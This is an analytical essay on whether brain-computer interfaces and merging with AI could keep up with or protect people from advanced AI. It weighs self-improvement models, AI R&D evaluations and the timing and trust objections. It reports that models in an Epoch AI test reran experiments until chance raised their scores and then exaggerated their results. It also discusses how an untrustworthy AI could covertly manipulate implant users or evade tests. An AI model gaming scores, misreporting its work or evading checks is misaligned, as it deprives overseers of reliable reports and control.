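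In reality, physical limits would end such a run, though nobody knows how much better AI would be by then. The table applies the formula to several values of *r*, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Source of the value | Each doubling takes | Growth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Forethought's example of a fizzle | 35% longer than the last | 32-fold in ten months |
| 0.8 | Low end of Epoch AI's range for image recognition | 19% longer | 64-fold in just under ten months |
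| 1 | The dividing line | The same time | 4,096-fold in a year |
| 1.4 | Epoch AI's median for image recognition | 18% less | No limit within six months |
| 2.4 | High end of the same range | 33% less | No limit within three months |

Epoch AI's range for image recognition therefore includes both outcomes. Its central estimates for other kinds of software vary just as widely, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates use the number of researchers in a field to measure effort and mostly cover narrow tasks. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the data weak and finds the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

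A fixed number of chips also limits how many experiments AI can run, however many ideas it has. Forethought thinks more efficient experiments and training could overcome much of this limit.

Whether AI self-improvement fizzles or explodes matters less for brain interfaces than one might expect. Even with *r* at 0.7, AI software would become about 30 times better in the first year, while an implant project that started at the same time would still be in animal tests.

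### The evidence from 2026

The model describes what would happen once AI can do all AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how close AI is to this in one respect, its ability to choose good experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the tasks under the same conditions, and compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task.

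The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models also had a fast and reliable score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though this could be chance with so few tasks.

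Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so this is only weak evidence that people are more inventive. But it shows that models could improve a great deal on this test without inventing anything.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that required invention. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, adjusted for its slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments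 until they got a better score by chance, then wrote reports that exaggerated what they had done.

Newer models that seemed to remember the paper did better but still fell short of its results. Even with the right idea, they had trouble carrying it out.

Reports from inside the AI companies are mixed too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its models, finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though it says AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

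The safety report and Kavukcuoglu could both be right, since AI can do a lot of useful work without speeding up the steps that set the overall pace. The report is probably the better guide because it assesses this exact question, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining his company's success in an interview.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic announced in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of the work, although AI could not yet design its own successor without help. But *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment of four leading companies that found no evidence that any of them relied on AI to set research agendas or make budget decisions. AI may be choosing most of the next experiments while people still choose the projects.

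At a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), some experts saw the use of AI to build AI as a step towards full automation and very rapid progress, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared in 2024, though progress may not have sped up in work that is hard to check. The abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

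On this evidence, AI is quickly getting better at AI research, but the runaway loop in Forethought's model hasn't started. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. An implant that takes six years to develop, starting now, would arrive after either date.

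### How fast neural recording improves

*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), by the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, found a long-term trend in brain interfaces. Across 56 studies from five decades, the number of neurons recorded at the same time doubled about every 7.4 years.

Growth has since been faster in animals, mainly because of optical imaging, as Urai, Doiron and colleagues show in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2022). In 2021 researchers used a microscope to record about a million neurons in a mouse. But this requires genetically altering the neurons so that they glow when active, and putting a window in the skull.

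Human implants have stayed closer to the old trend. The first participant in the BrainGate trials received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first participant received 1,024 in 2024, which is one doubling every 5.9 years. Neuralink plans a device with 16,000 channels. If the company implanted it in 2030, the number would have doubled every 1.5 years since 2024, so a well-funded company might beat the trend by a wide margin.

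The table shows what the different rates would mean over three years.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI's efficiency with experiments | 3 months | 4,096-fold |
| Quality of AI's final results | 14.6 months | 5.5-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once | 7.4 years | 1.3-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, with progress ten times as fast | About 9 months | 17-fold |

If AI sped up progress in neural recording tenfold, as Amodei expects for biology, AI's efficiency would still grow about 250 times as much. Recording would have to improve almost 30 times as fast as it used to just to match a three-month doubling time.

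But these numbers are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show how far ahead AI would be. An AI that uses its experiments 4,096 times as efficiently isn't 4,096 times as intelligent, and an interface with twice as many neurons isn't twice as useful. Each doubling of electrodes improves signal quality by only about the same amount as the previous doubling.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. The quality of AI's final results would grow 5.5-fold in three years, while the number of neurons recorded would grow 17-fold if recording improved ten times as fast. The three-month doubling time for AI also comes from less than a year of data. Its margin of error runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so growth over three years could be anywhere from 150-fold to more than 2 million-fold.

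A sounder comparison is how long each round of improvement takes. Unless AI finds a reliable substitute for long tests in living tissue, developers will be able to replace the AI many times before they can replace the implant.

### Ten bits per second

A faster implant would also help less if its user can't think any faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, tries to measure this limit. It estimates that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but act on only about ten.

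The estimate comes from many different activities. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the text before it makes it fairly predictable, so typing conveys about ten bits per second. In one record attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 43 billion billion arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits, which works out to about 12 bits per second.

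Estimates for speech are often higher, such as the 40 bits per second that Paradromics uses. A 2019 comparison of 17 languages found a rate of about 39 bits per second by measuring how well each syllable predicts the next. A listener who uses the whole conversation can predict more, so each syllable gives them less new information, and the true rate depends on how much they already know.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behavior runs at about ten bits per second. They think Musk would also get about ten bits per second from an implant, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Neuralink's fastest participant has reached 11.32 bits per second, so the best cursor control is already close to their estimate.

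Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, object to the estimate in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). They argue that it mostly counts deliberate choices and leaves out the constant adjustments people make to keep their balance or hold an object. If so, an interface could use much more of the brain's output to control a robot's body, though it is less clear that this would help anyone discuss a difficult question with an AI.

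People may also think much more than they express. An implant that read half-formed plans might collect information that people never type or say. Zheng and Meister suspect that deliberate thought is about as slow as behaviour, but nobody has measured the information rate of unexpressed thoughts.

### Bostrom's case against brain interfaces

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about information going into the brain in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data wouldn't make people think or learn much faster, because they would still have to make sense of it with the same brain.

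To remove that limit, engineers would have to upgrade the parts of the brain used for understanding, which make up most of it. Bostrom points out that a machine able to do all that would itself be a general AI. It could run on an ordinary computer, without surgery.

This is a strong argument against expecting interfaces to produce superintelligent people before superintelligent AI exists. It is a weaker argument against expecting smaller improvements. An implant that strengthened memory, for example, could help someone think better without replacing most of the brain. People might also want an AI connected to their brain, even if it would work just as well without the connection, so that they could take part in what it does.

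### How well people and AI work together

Studies of people using AI on a screen give some idea of what a closer connection might achieve. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions.

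For example, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, but the doctors with access to it often didn't use its better answers.

A faster connection wouldn't obviously fix this. The doctors could read GPT-4's answer in seconds, but they had trouble knowing when to trust it. An interface might help if it let the AI detect a person's doubts or explain itself better. If it only delivered the same answers sooner, people would still have to decide whether to trust them. These studies used older AI and people with little practice using it, so trained teams could do better.

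Human decisions also take time, and a faster AI doesn't shorten them. Suppose a person and an AI spend ten hours on a problem, including one hour in which the person makes decisions. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the pair still needs about an hour and five minutes, while an AI that made the decisions itself could finish in six minutes. A better interface would reduce the time the person spends typing and reading during that hour, but not the time spent thinking.

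### McConaghy's growing machine part

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy thinks merged humans could keep up because most of a merged person would eventually be machine. He calls his programme bci/acc, short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he argues that attempts to slow AI down will fail because a single country or company that refused could overtake the rest. He wants to make people able to compete with AI instead.

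McConaghy, in *bci/acc*, a set of slides, sets out how he expects this to happen:

1. People start with devices that need no surgery. They send silent messages using eye tracking or simple brain signals, and read the replies on smart glasses.
2. Demand for better performance, and fear of AI, persuade governments to allow implants for healthy people. If large countries refuse, smaller ones go first.
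3. The connection between brain and computer gets faster, so people can use more of the computer's memory and processing power, which he puts at 100 or more times the brain's.
4. The machine part does as much of the thinking as the biological part, and later far more. McConaghy insists that it is all still the same person.
5. Eventually the person runs entirely on silicon.

A user can connect the same implant to a new AI model as soon as it comes out, just as someone with an old keyboard can use the latest chatbot. This partly gets around the problem of slow hardware, because the machine part would improve as fast as AI does even if the electrodes stayed the same for ten years. Comparing AI's progress with growth in the number of recorded neurons therefore underestimates what a merged person could do.

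But the machine part's speed is only an advantage if it doesn't have to wait for the biological part. An independent AI of the same quality will be faster than a machine part that has to check every decision with a brain that answers at about ten bits per second. If the machine part doesn't check, most of what it does will happen without the person's involvement. McConaghy answers that a tool becomes part of someone who uses it skilfully, as a bicycle does, but a bicycle doesn't choose where to go. For the machine part to count as the same person, its choices would at least have to change when the person's wishes do, and a faster connection alone wouldn't guarantee that.

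His final step also goes beyond what a brain interface can do, because running a person entirely on silicon would require something like mind uploading.

### Supervising AI instead of matching it

People may not need to think as fast as AI to control it. Directors run a company without doing all its employees' work, and patients can choose operations they couldn't perform. If people only have to set goals, approve important decisions and stop an AI that misbehaves, ten bits per second could be plenty. Over an eight-hour day, that rate comes to 288,000 bits, or about 58,000 words of English, which is the length of a short novel and more instruction than most managers give in a day.

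The harder part of supervision is finding out what the AI has done. In Epoch AI's test, the models' reports left out or played down the repeated experiments that had improved their scores. Owen and Bye found this by going through the models' work, and they concluded that people would have to check all such research carefully. Checking that carefully was manageable for a few projects but wouldn't be for thousands.

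Jaffe and Sherburn gave most of the checking to another AI. It searched every run for submissions that broke the rules, and people then reviewed the ones it flagged. This lets a few people supervise a lot of work, but they can miss anything the AI checker fails to flag. A more reliable checker would help them more than a faster connection to their brains.

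## Whether merging made possible by AI can protect against AI

Musk and Altman hope that merging will make advanced AI less dangerous to people. They reason that AI will eventually make people obsolete unless they merge with it, which *AI as IA* (2025) points out is a common argument among supporters of human enhancement. But in most forecasts where merging comes soon, advanced AI develops the interfaces. The circularity objection is that merging can't protect people from that AI if it has to exist, and people have to trust it, before they can merge.

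### The argument step by step

Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none of them seems to have set out the whole of it. A reconstruction looks like this:

1. Without very capable AI, people can't develop interfaces good enough for merging in time.
2. AI that capable is either dangerous itself or soon leads to AI that is.
3. Something other than merging therefore has to keep people safe until enough of them have merged.
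4. If that other protection fails, merging comes too late. If it works, people don't need merging to be safe.
5. So merging can't be what makes advanced AI safe.

The argument combines three objections that need different answers. The first is that the danger comes before the protection. The second is that nobody should use a device that can write into people's brains unless the AI that designed it is already safe. The third is that if the AI is that safe, merging would not make people any safer.

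A reader's reply to *We have to Upgrade* (2023), an essay by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, comes closest to making the whole argument. The reader could imagine major upgrades to human intelligence in 30 years at the earliest. The reader expected that in almost every future where they came that fast, superintelligence would already exist and wouldn't have killed everyone.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the blogger niplav argues that an unaligned AI, one whose goals don't match what people want, would have a reason to get rid of any human who was merged with it and could interfere with its plans, so merging helps only if the AI is already aligned. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in a comment on McCaleb's essay that he wouldn't give an advanced AI access to human brains unless he trusted it. He also thinks merging would be redundant with an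 AI that wanted to help, because it would understand people perfectly well through speech.

### Three dates

The timing objection depends on three dates. Let *A* be when AI can greatly speed up work on interfaces, *B* when enough people have merged to make a difference, and *C* when AI becomes dangerous unless people have some further protection. Merging helps only if *B* comes before *C*. If *D* is the development time that remains at date *A*, including the time it takes to give people the devices, then the condition is

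$$C - A > D$$

In the middle estimate for one new generation of implants, *D* is at least 5.9 years. If *A* is the start of 2029, something else has to keep AI safe until at least late 2034. In the fast case, *D* is two years, so the other protection has to last until 2031. If full merging takes three generations of implants, *D* is 12.7 years in the middle estimate.

The gap between *A* and *C* may last only a few years unless governments lengthen it. McCaleb thought people would lose control of AI two to three years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at every kind of thinking. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, worries that the dangerous part of AI development could take a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). He wants governments to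 stretch it to perhaps a decade. The group's *AI 2040* describes how they might do so, in a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The table treats these periods as the gap between *A* and *C* and shows whether merging would come in time.

| Gap between *A* and *C* | *D* = 2 years | *D* = 5.9 years | *D* = 12.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Larsen's fear) | Too late | Too late | Too late |
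| 2 to 3 years (McCaleb) | Just in time, at best | Too late | Too late |
| 10 years (*AI 2040*) | In time | In time | Too late |

These values of *D* only cover the time until regulators approve the device, so *B* comes later. How much later depends on how merging is supposed to protect people. If a thousand merged researchers could make AI safe, surgeons could operate on all of them within months. If the protection works by linking AI to what humanity as a whole wants, as Musk suggests, that might require billions of implants. Even if surgeons could implant a billion people in ten years, *D* would be almost 16 years in the middle estimate.

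Nobody will know *C* in advance, so it also helps to estimate how likely merging is to come first. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous in each year after *A*. The chance that people reach *B* first is then 0.9<sup>*D*</sup>, which is 81% for 2 years, 54% for 5.9 years and 26% for 12.7 years. On these assumptions, every year that engineers cut from *D* raises that chance, even if they can't be sure of finishing in time.

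But work on interfaces might also bring *C* closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this possibility in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI researchers might use a half-finished theory of how the brain stores knowledge before anyone could build an implant with it. niplav adds that people who make AI more powerful could use better interfaces just as well as people who make it safer.

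Yudkowsky and Soares don't think interfaces will let people keep up with AI. They compare the idea to building cyborg horses to compete with the first mass-produced cars. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but nobody would have built one before the racing car. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thinks human enhancement would keep people level with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. He therefore expects any benefit to come from better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI.

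### AI that helps with brains but isn't dangerous

The second premise assumes that AI able to speed up interface work is dangerous or soon will be. *A* could come well before *C* if weaker AI could speed up the work. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using AI that is smarter than GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2 but less capable than AGI to develop brain implants and other ways of making people smarter. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants developers to stop short of AGI and build powerful tools that people can control.

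For interfaces, this is more promising than it may sound, because design takes up so little of the time. Suppose weaker AI makes design only three times as fast instead of ten, and animal tests 1.5 times as fast instead of twice, while the later steps speed up as in the middle estimate. One generation then takes

$$\frac{3}{3} + \frac{3}{1.5} + 1.6 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 7.1 \text{ years}$$

That is only 1.2 years longer than with transformative AI. If the weaker AI were available at the start of 2027, engineers could use it to finish a better version of today's implants in early 2034, several months sooner than if they waited for transformative AI and began in 2029.

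Narrow tools also need much less trust. A program that predicts how an electrode's coating will age has no plans of its own, and engineers can check its predictions against what happens. So for modest interfaces, this reply answers much of the objection about trust as well as the one about timing.

It works less well for merging in the full sense. Someone first has to discover how brains represent ideas, and general AI is good at the wide-ranging research this takes. The AI agents that have already helped with decoding and operated on a mouse were general models, and a model that can plan neuroscience experiments can probably plan AI experiments too. Even if interface developers used only narrow tools, other companies could keep building general AI, and *C* would not change. A commenter on the *Biological superintelligence* post thinks the general view is that interfaces good enough to extend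 the brain are unlikely to come before AGI.

### Halting AI while people catch up

If weaker AI isn't enough, governments could try to delay *C*. In the three-date test, delaying *C* by a year helps exactly as much as bringing *D* forward by a year. Another reader of McCaleb's essay, who had left a neuroscience PhD for machine learning and later turned to AI safety, thought it would be easier to delay the point when people lose control, and wanted to delay it by about 20 years.

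Yudkowsky has long proposed combining a halt to AI development with human enhancement. tsvibt, who works on increasing human intelligence, explains the idea in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). AGI would be delayed, and much smarter people would then work out how to align it, without needing to keep pace with AI or overpower it. In a debate on the LessWrong forum, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant doubts that people with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another replies that they would only have to build one that wanted what people want.

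The most detailed plan for such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for many near-frontier models of 2025. Developers would need approval for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would track AI chips, and governments would restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as driving cars.

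The research restrictions matter because the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold a year, or roughly 650-fold over 5.9 years. If a government limited only the size of training runs, that limit would be much weaker by the time one generation of implants was ready.

A halt by one country wouldn't last long enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it could gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years. That would be long enough for one generation of implants in the fast case, but not in the middle case.

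How far AI advances before governments stop it also matters. Scher and colleagues want to stop it before it can automate AI research, partly because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. That point would probably come before *A*, so interface developers would lose most of the expected speed-up. Without that speed-up, one generation of interfaces takes 12 years and three take 28. But the agreement might last for decades, long enough for people to develop interfaces without transformative AI. The first premise would then be false, and the objection would no longer apply.

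*AI 2040* takes a different approach in which, according to one of its authors, people would have many years with AI at roughly human level before anyone built superintelligence. Interface developers would keep most of the speed-up while *C* moved away. But the same AI could help people build more powerful AI, so governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues want to avoid controlling use because it would require much more intrusive inspections.

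Both plans need governments to cooperate more than they have so far, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for theirs doesn't exist yet. If governments did cooperate, the timing objection would be much weaker. But then the halt, rather than merging, would protect people, at least until it ended. On The Jim Rutt Show, McConaghy objected that slowing AI down leaves the original problem unsolved. *A Path to Human Autonomy* likewise treats delay as useful only if people spend the time preparing. Merging could count as a safeguard if merged people made it safe to end the halt, for example by solving alignment.

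### Would smarter people make AI safer?

tsvibt thinks they would, and offers a simple test. Making everyone less intelligent wouldn't make extinction less likely. It would be a strange coincidence if people today had exactly the best level of intelligence for avoiding it. So more intelligence probably helps. tsvibt also argues that building AGI safely needs unusually good thinking, because people may not survive a failed first attempt and so can't learn by trial and error.

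An *AI 2040* co-author, replying to readers, is less sure. Many people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, and smarter ones might race faster. Implants could also have side effects. The co-author imagines a million people using an early version that makes them slightly insane and trying to build superintelligence in their basements, while scientists are still working on a safer version. tsvibt answers that smarter researchers would see the danger more clearly and find it harder to dismiss warnings from other very smart people.

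The test is reasonable for an increase in everyone's intelligence, but merging would start with a small group, and it would matter a great deal who they were and what they worked on. tsvibt accepts that a technology only a few people can use may help them get around society's rules, and expects better results if it becomes widely available. In a halt, making it widely available would take more years of surgery before *B*.

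It is also unclear whether interfaces would make people much smarter. *AI 2040* doesn't expect them to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations (45 to 60 IQ points). Genetic changes to embryos might do more, but the children would have to grow up first. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, which defends that approach, concedes that it would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. Adults could use implants straight away, but nobody knows how to build one that improves thinking.

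### Who would control the implant

Even if there is enough time, people still have to trust the device. An interface that an AI helped design has several parts, and different people or programs may control them.

| Part | Who might control it | What an untrustworthy AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and chip | The manufacturer | Include a way to stimulate the brain that nobody asked for |
| Decoder | The company, through its software | Change the meaning of what the user says |
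| Stimulation program | An AI that responds to the user's brain activity | Influence the user's moods or choices |
| Updates | Whoever can approve new software | Replace a program that testers had checked |

The danger is much smaller if the device can only read brain activity. niplav points out that an AI couldn't then take over someone's brain directly, though it could learn more about human psychology. It could also misreport the user's words, but the user could notice this on the screen.

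Writing to the brain is more dangerous than reading from it because people have little defence against it. niplav argues that humans have some resistance to persuasion because they evolved among others who tried to manipulate them with words, but they never had to resist someone who could change the activity of their neurons directly. A person also could not approve each pulse in advance. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* discusses medical systems that continually adjust brain activity in response to what they record, and such systems are useful only if they act without waiting for approval.

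*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes that AI with access to someone's brain should have a duty to act in that person's interest, as a trustee or doctor does. It recommends building this duty into the AI and backing it with laws, oversight bodies and changes to how companies are run. Outside oversight could stop a company from selling users' brain data or using stimulation to keep them as customers. But developers can build in the duty only if they know how to make the AI follow it, which for very capable AI is the alignment problem again.

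### Checking a design that nobody could have invented

People can often check things they couldn't have come up with. A mathematician can follow a proof that someone else took years to find, and doctors use drugs that trials have shown to help, even when they don't fully understand how the drugs work. In the same way, people might safely use an implant that only an AI could have designed.

Some parts of an implant are fairly easy to check. Engineers can take sample chips apart and measure how much current they deliver. A separate, simple circuit from another manufacturer could block any pulse above a fixed limit, whatever the main program did. A second decoder built by a different team could read the same recordings, and a large disagreement between the two decoders would show that something was wrong. Updates could require approval from an independent laboratory, and the user could have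 a switch that physically disconnects the power.

It is much harder to check what the stimulation does to someone's thinking. A log can record every pulse, but inspectors would have to know how the pulses affect thinking. If scientists relied on an AI to work that out, they might also have to rely on it to explain the log.

Testers could still measure the effects. Suppose a user faces many choices between two equally attractive options, and a computer randomly switches the stimulation on or off before each one. If stimulation raises the share of times the user picks the first option from 50% to 55%, testers need about 1,560 choices in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the formula for comparing two treatments. At 100 choices a day, that takes about a month. Detecting a change from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 choices in each condition, or more than two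 years for one user.

A test like this can find a steady influence on ordinary choices, but it can't rule out one that begins only after the test, or only when the user has to decide something important, such as whether to shut down an AI. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A very capable AI might hide its behaviour better than Volkswagen did. Testers also couldn't rely on the AI's own account of its work, given that the models in Epoch AI's experiment exaggerated their results.

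Keeping an implant simple does more to make it trustworthy than testing it. If an AI designs a better electrode and people run it with a short program they understand, the AI needs no access to anyone's brain. Careful checks could probably make speech and vision implants built this way trustworthy. Merging in the full sense doesn't allow this separation, because the point is to connect the brain to a very capable AI. The trust objection is therefore weak against ordinary implants but strong against the kind of merging that is supposed to protect people.

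### Would safe AI make merging unnecessary?

Merging might still offer protection even if developers build an AI that people can trust with their brains, because one safe AI doesn't make every other AI safe. Another company might build a dangerous one five years later, and merged people might be better able to deal with it. The redundancy objection therefore doesn't show that a trustworthy AI would remove the problem merging was meant to solve.

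They would probably be less useful for this than the safe AI itself, which could respond much faster without waiting for human brains. niplav similarly argues that if an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, they lose the advantage once AI becomes twice as capable. That would take 3 to 15 months if AI's general ability doubled as fast as either measure in TasteVal. Merging would protect people against later systems only if the interface kept improving as quickly as AI did.

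People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI attacking them. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one contributor expects AI to surpass people within about five years unless something changes, and thinks humanity could lose power suddenly or gradually. Companies and governments might hand AI one decision after another because it decides better and faster. Even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted, most people could end up with little say.

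Merging looks more useful here, since it could keep people involved in decisions that AI would otherwise make alone. But a company that handed decisions to AI to save time would have the same reason to avoid merged employees, who would still slow things down. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people, or give everyone a share of the income from AI, could protect human influence without surgery. If merging were expensive, it could give a small group even more power.

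Some supporters of merging hope it would protect us by tying an AI's motives to ours. Strad, a recent graduate who finds the idea comforting, suggests that making an AI part of us would do this more strongly than programming could. That might happen if the AI developed slowly around one person's wishes. But the AI could also influence the person, and connecting the two doesn't by itself determine whose goals prevail. *Be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a proposal to extend the brain with AI, requires that the system not severely distort the person's core values. That requirement is sensible, but meeting it means solving a version of the alignment problem before the merge.

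Merging might therefore still be useful even if the first capable AI is safe, but the redundancy objection means that supporters have to name a remaining danger and explain why merging would deal with it better than safe AI or good laws would. Nobody has done this convincingly for full merging.

Shulman gives one example of an interface that might pass this test, and it doesn't involve merging. If a device could reliably show whether someone was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders could use it to convince each other that they were keeping to an agreement on AI. The device would only have to read brain activity, and testing a few dozen people would be enough. A leader who didn't know about a secret project could truthfully deny it, so inspectors would still have to track chips. But the device could make it easier to agree on a halt, and so give people more time for everything else.

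### Merging for its own sake

People may want to merge with AI even if it doesn't make them safer. They might want a better memory or a new sense, or to understand ideas that an unaided brain can't. Some would like to take part in what AI does instead of watching it. People with paralysis already have good reasons to use brain interfaces, whatever happens with superintelligence.

If people want to merge with AI for its own sake and not for protection, merging no longer has to come before *C*. People could first make AI safe by other means, then take as long as they liked over the implants. Companies could wait for ten years of safety data, and volunteers could start with devices that surgeons can remove. Some people might skip implants altogether. Shulman expects advanced AI to develop whole brain emulation, a form of mind uploading, quickly, and thinks emulation would probably do far more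 than an interface.

Fear of being left behind would be a poor reason to hurry. Anyone who wants to connect their brain to an AI has even more reason than other people to make sure the AI is safe first.
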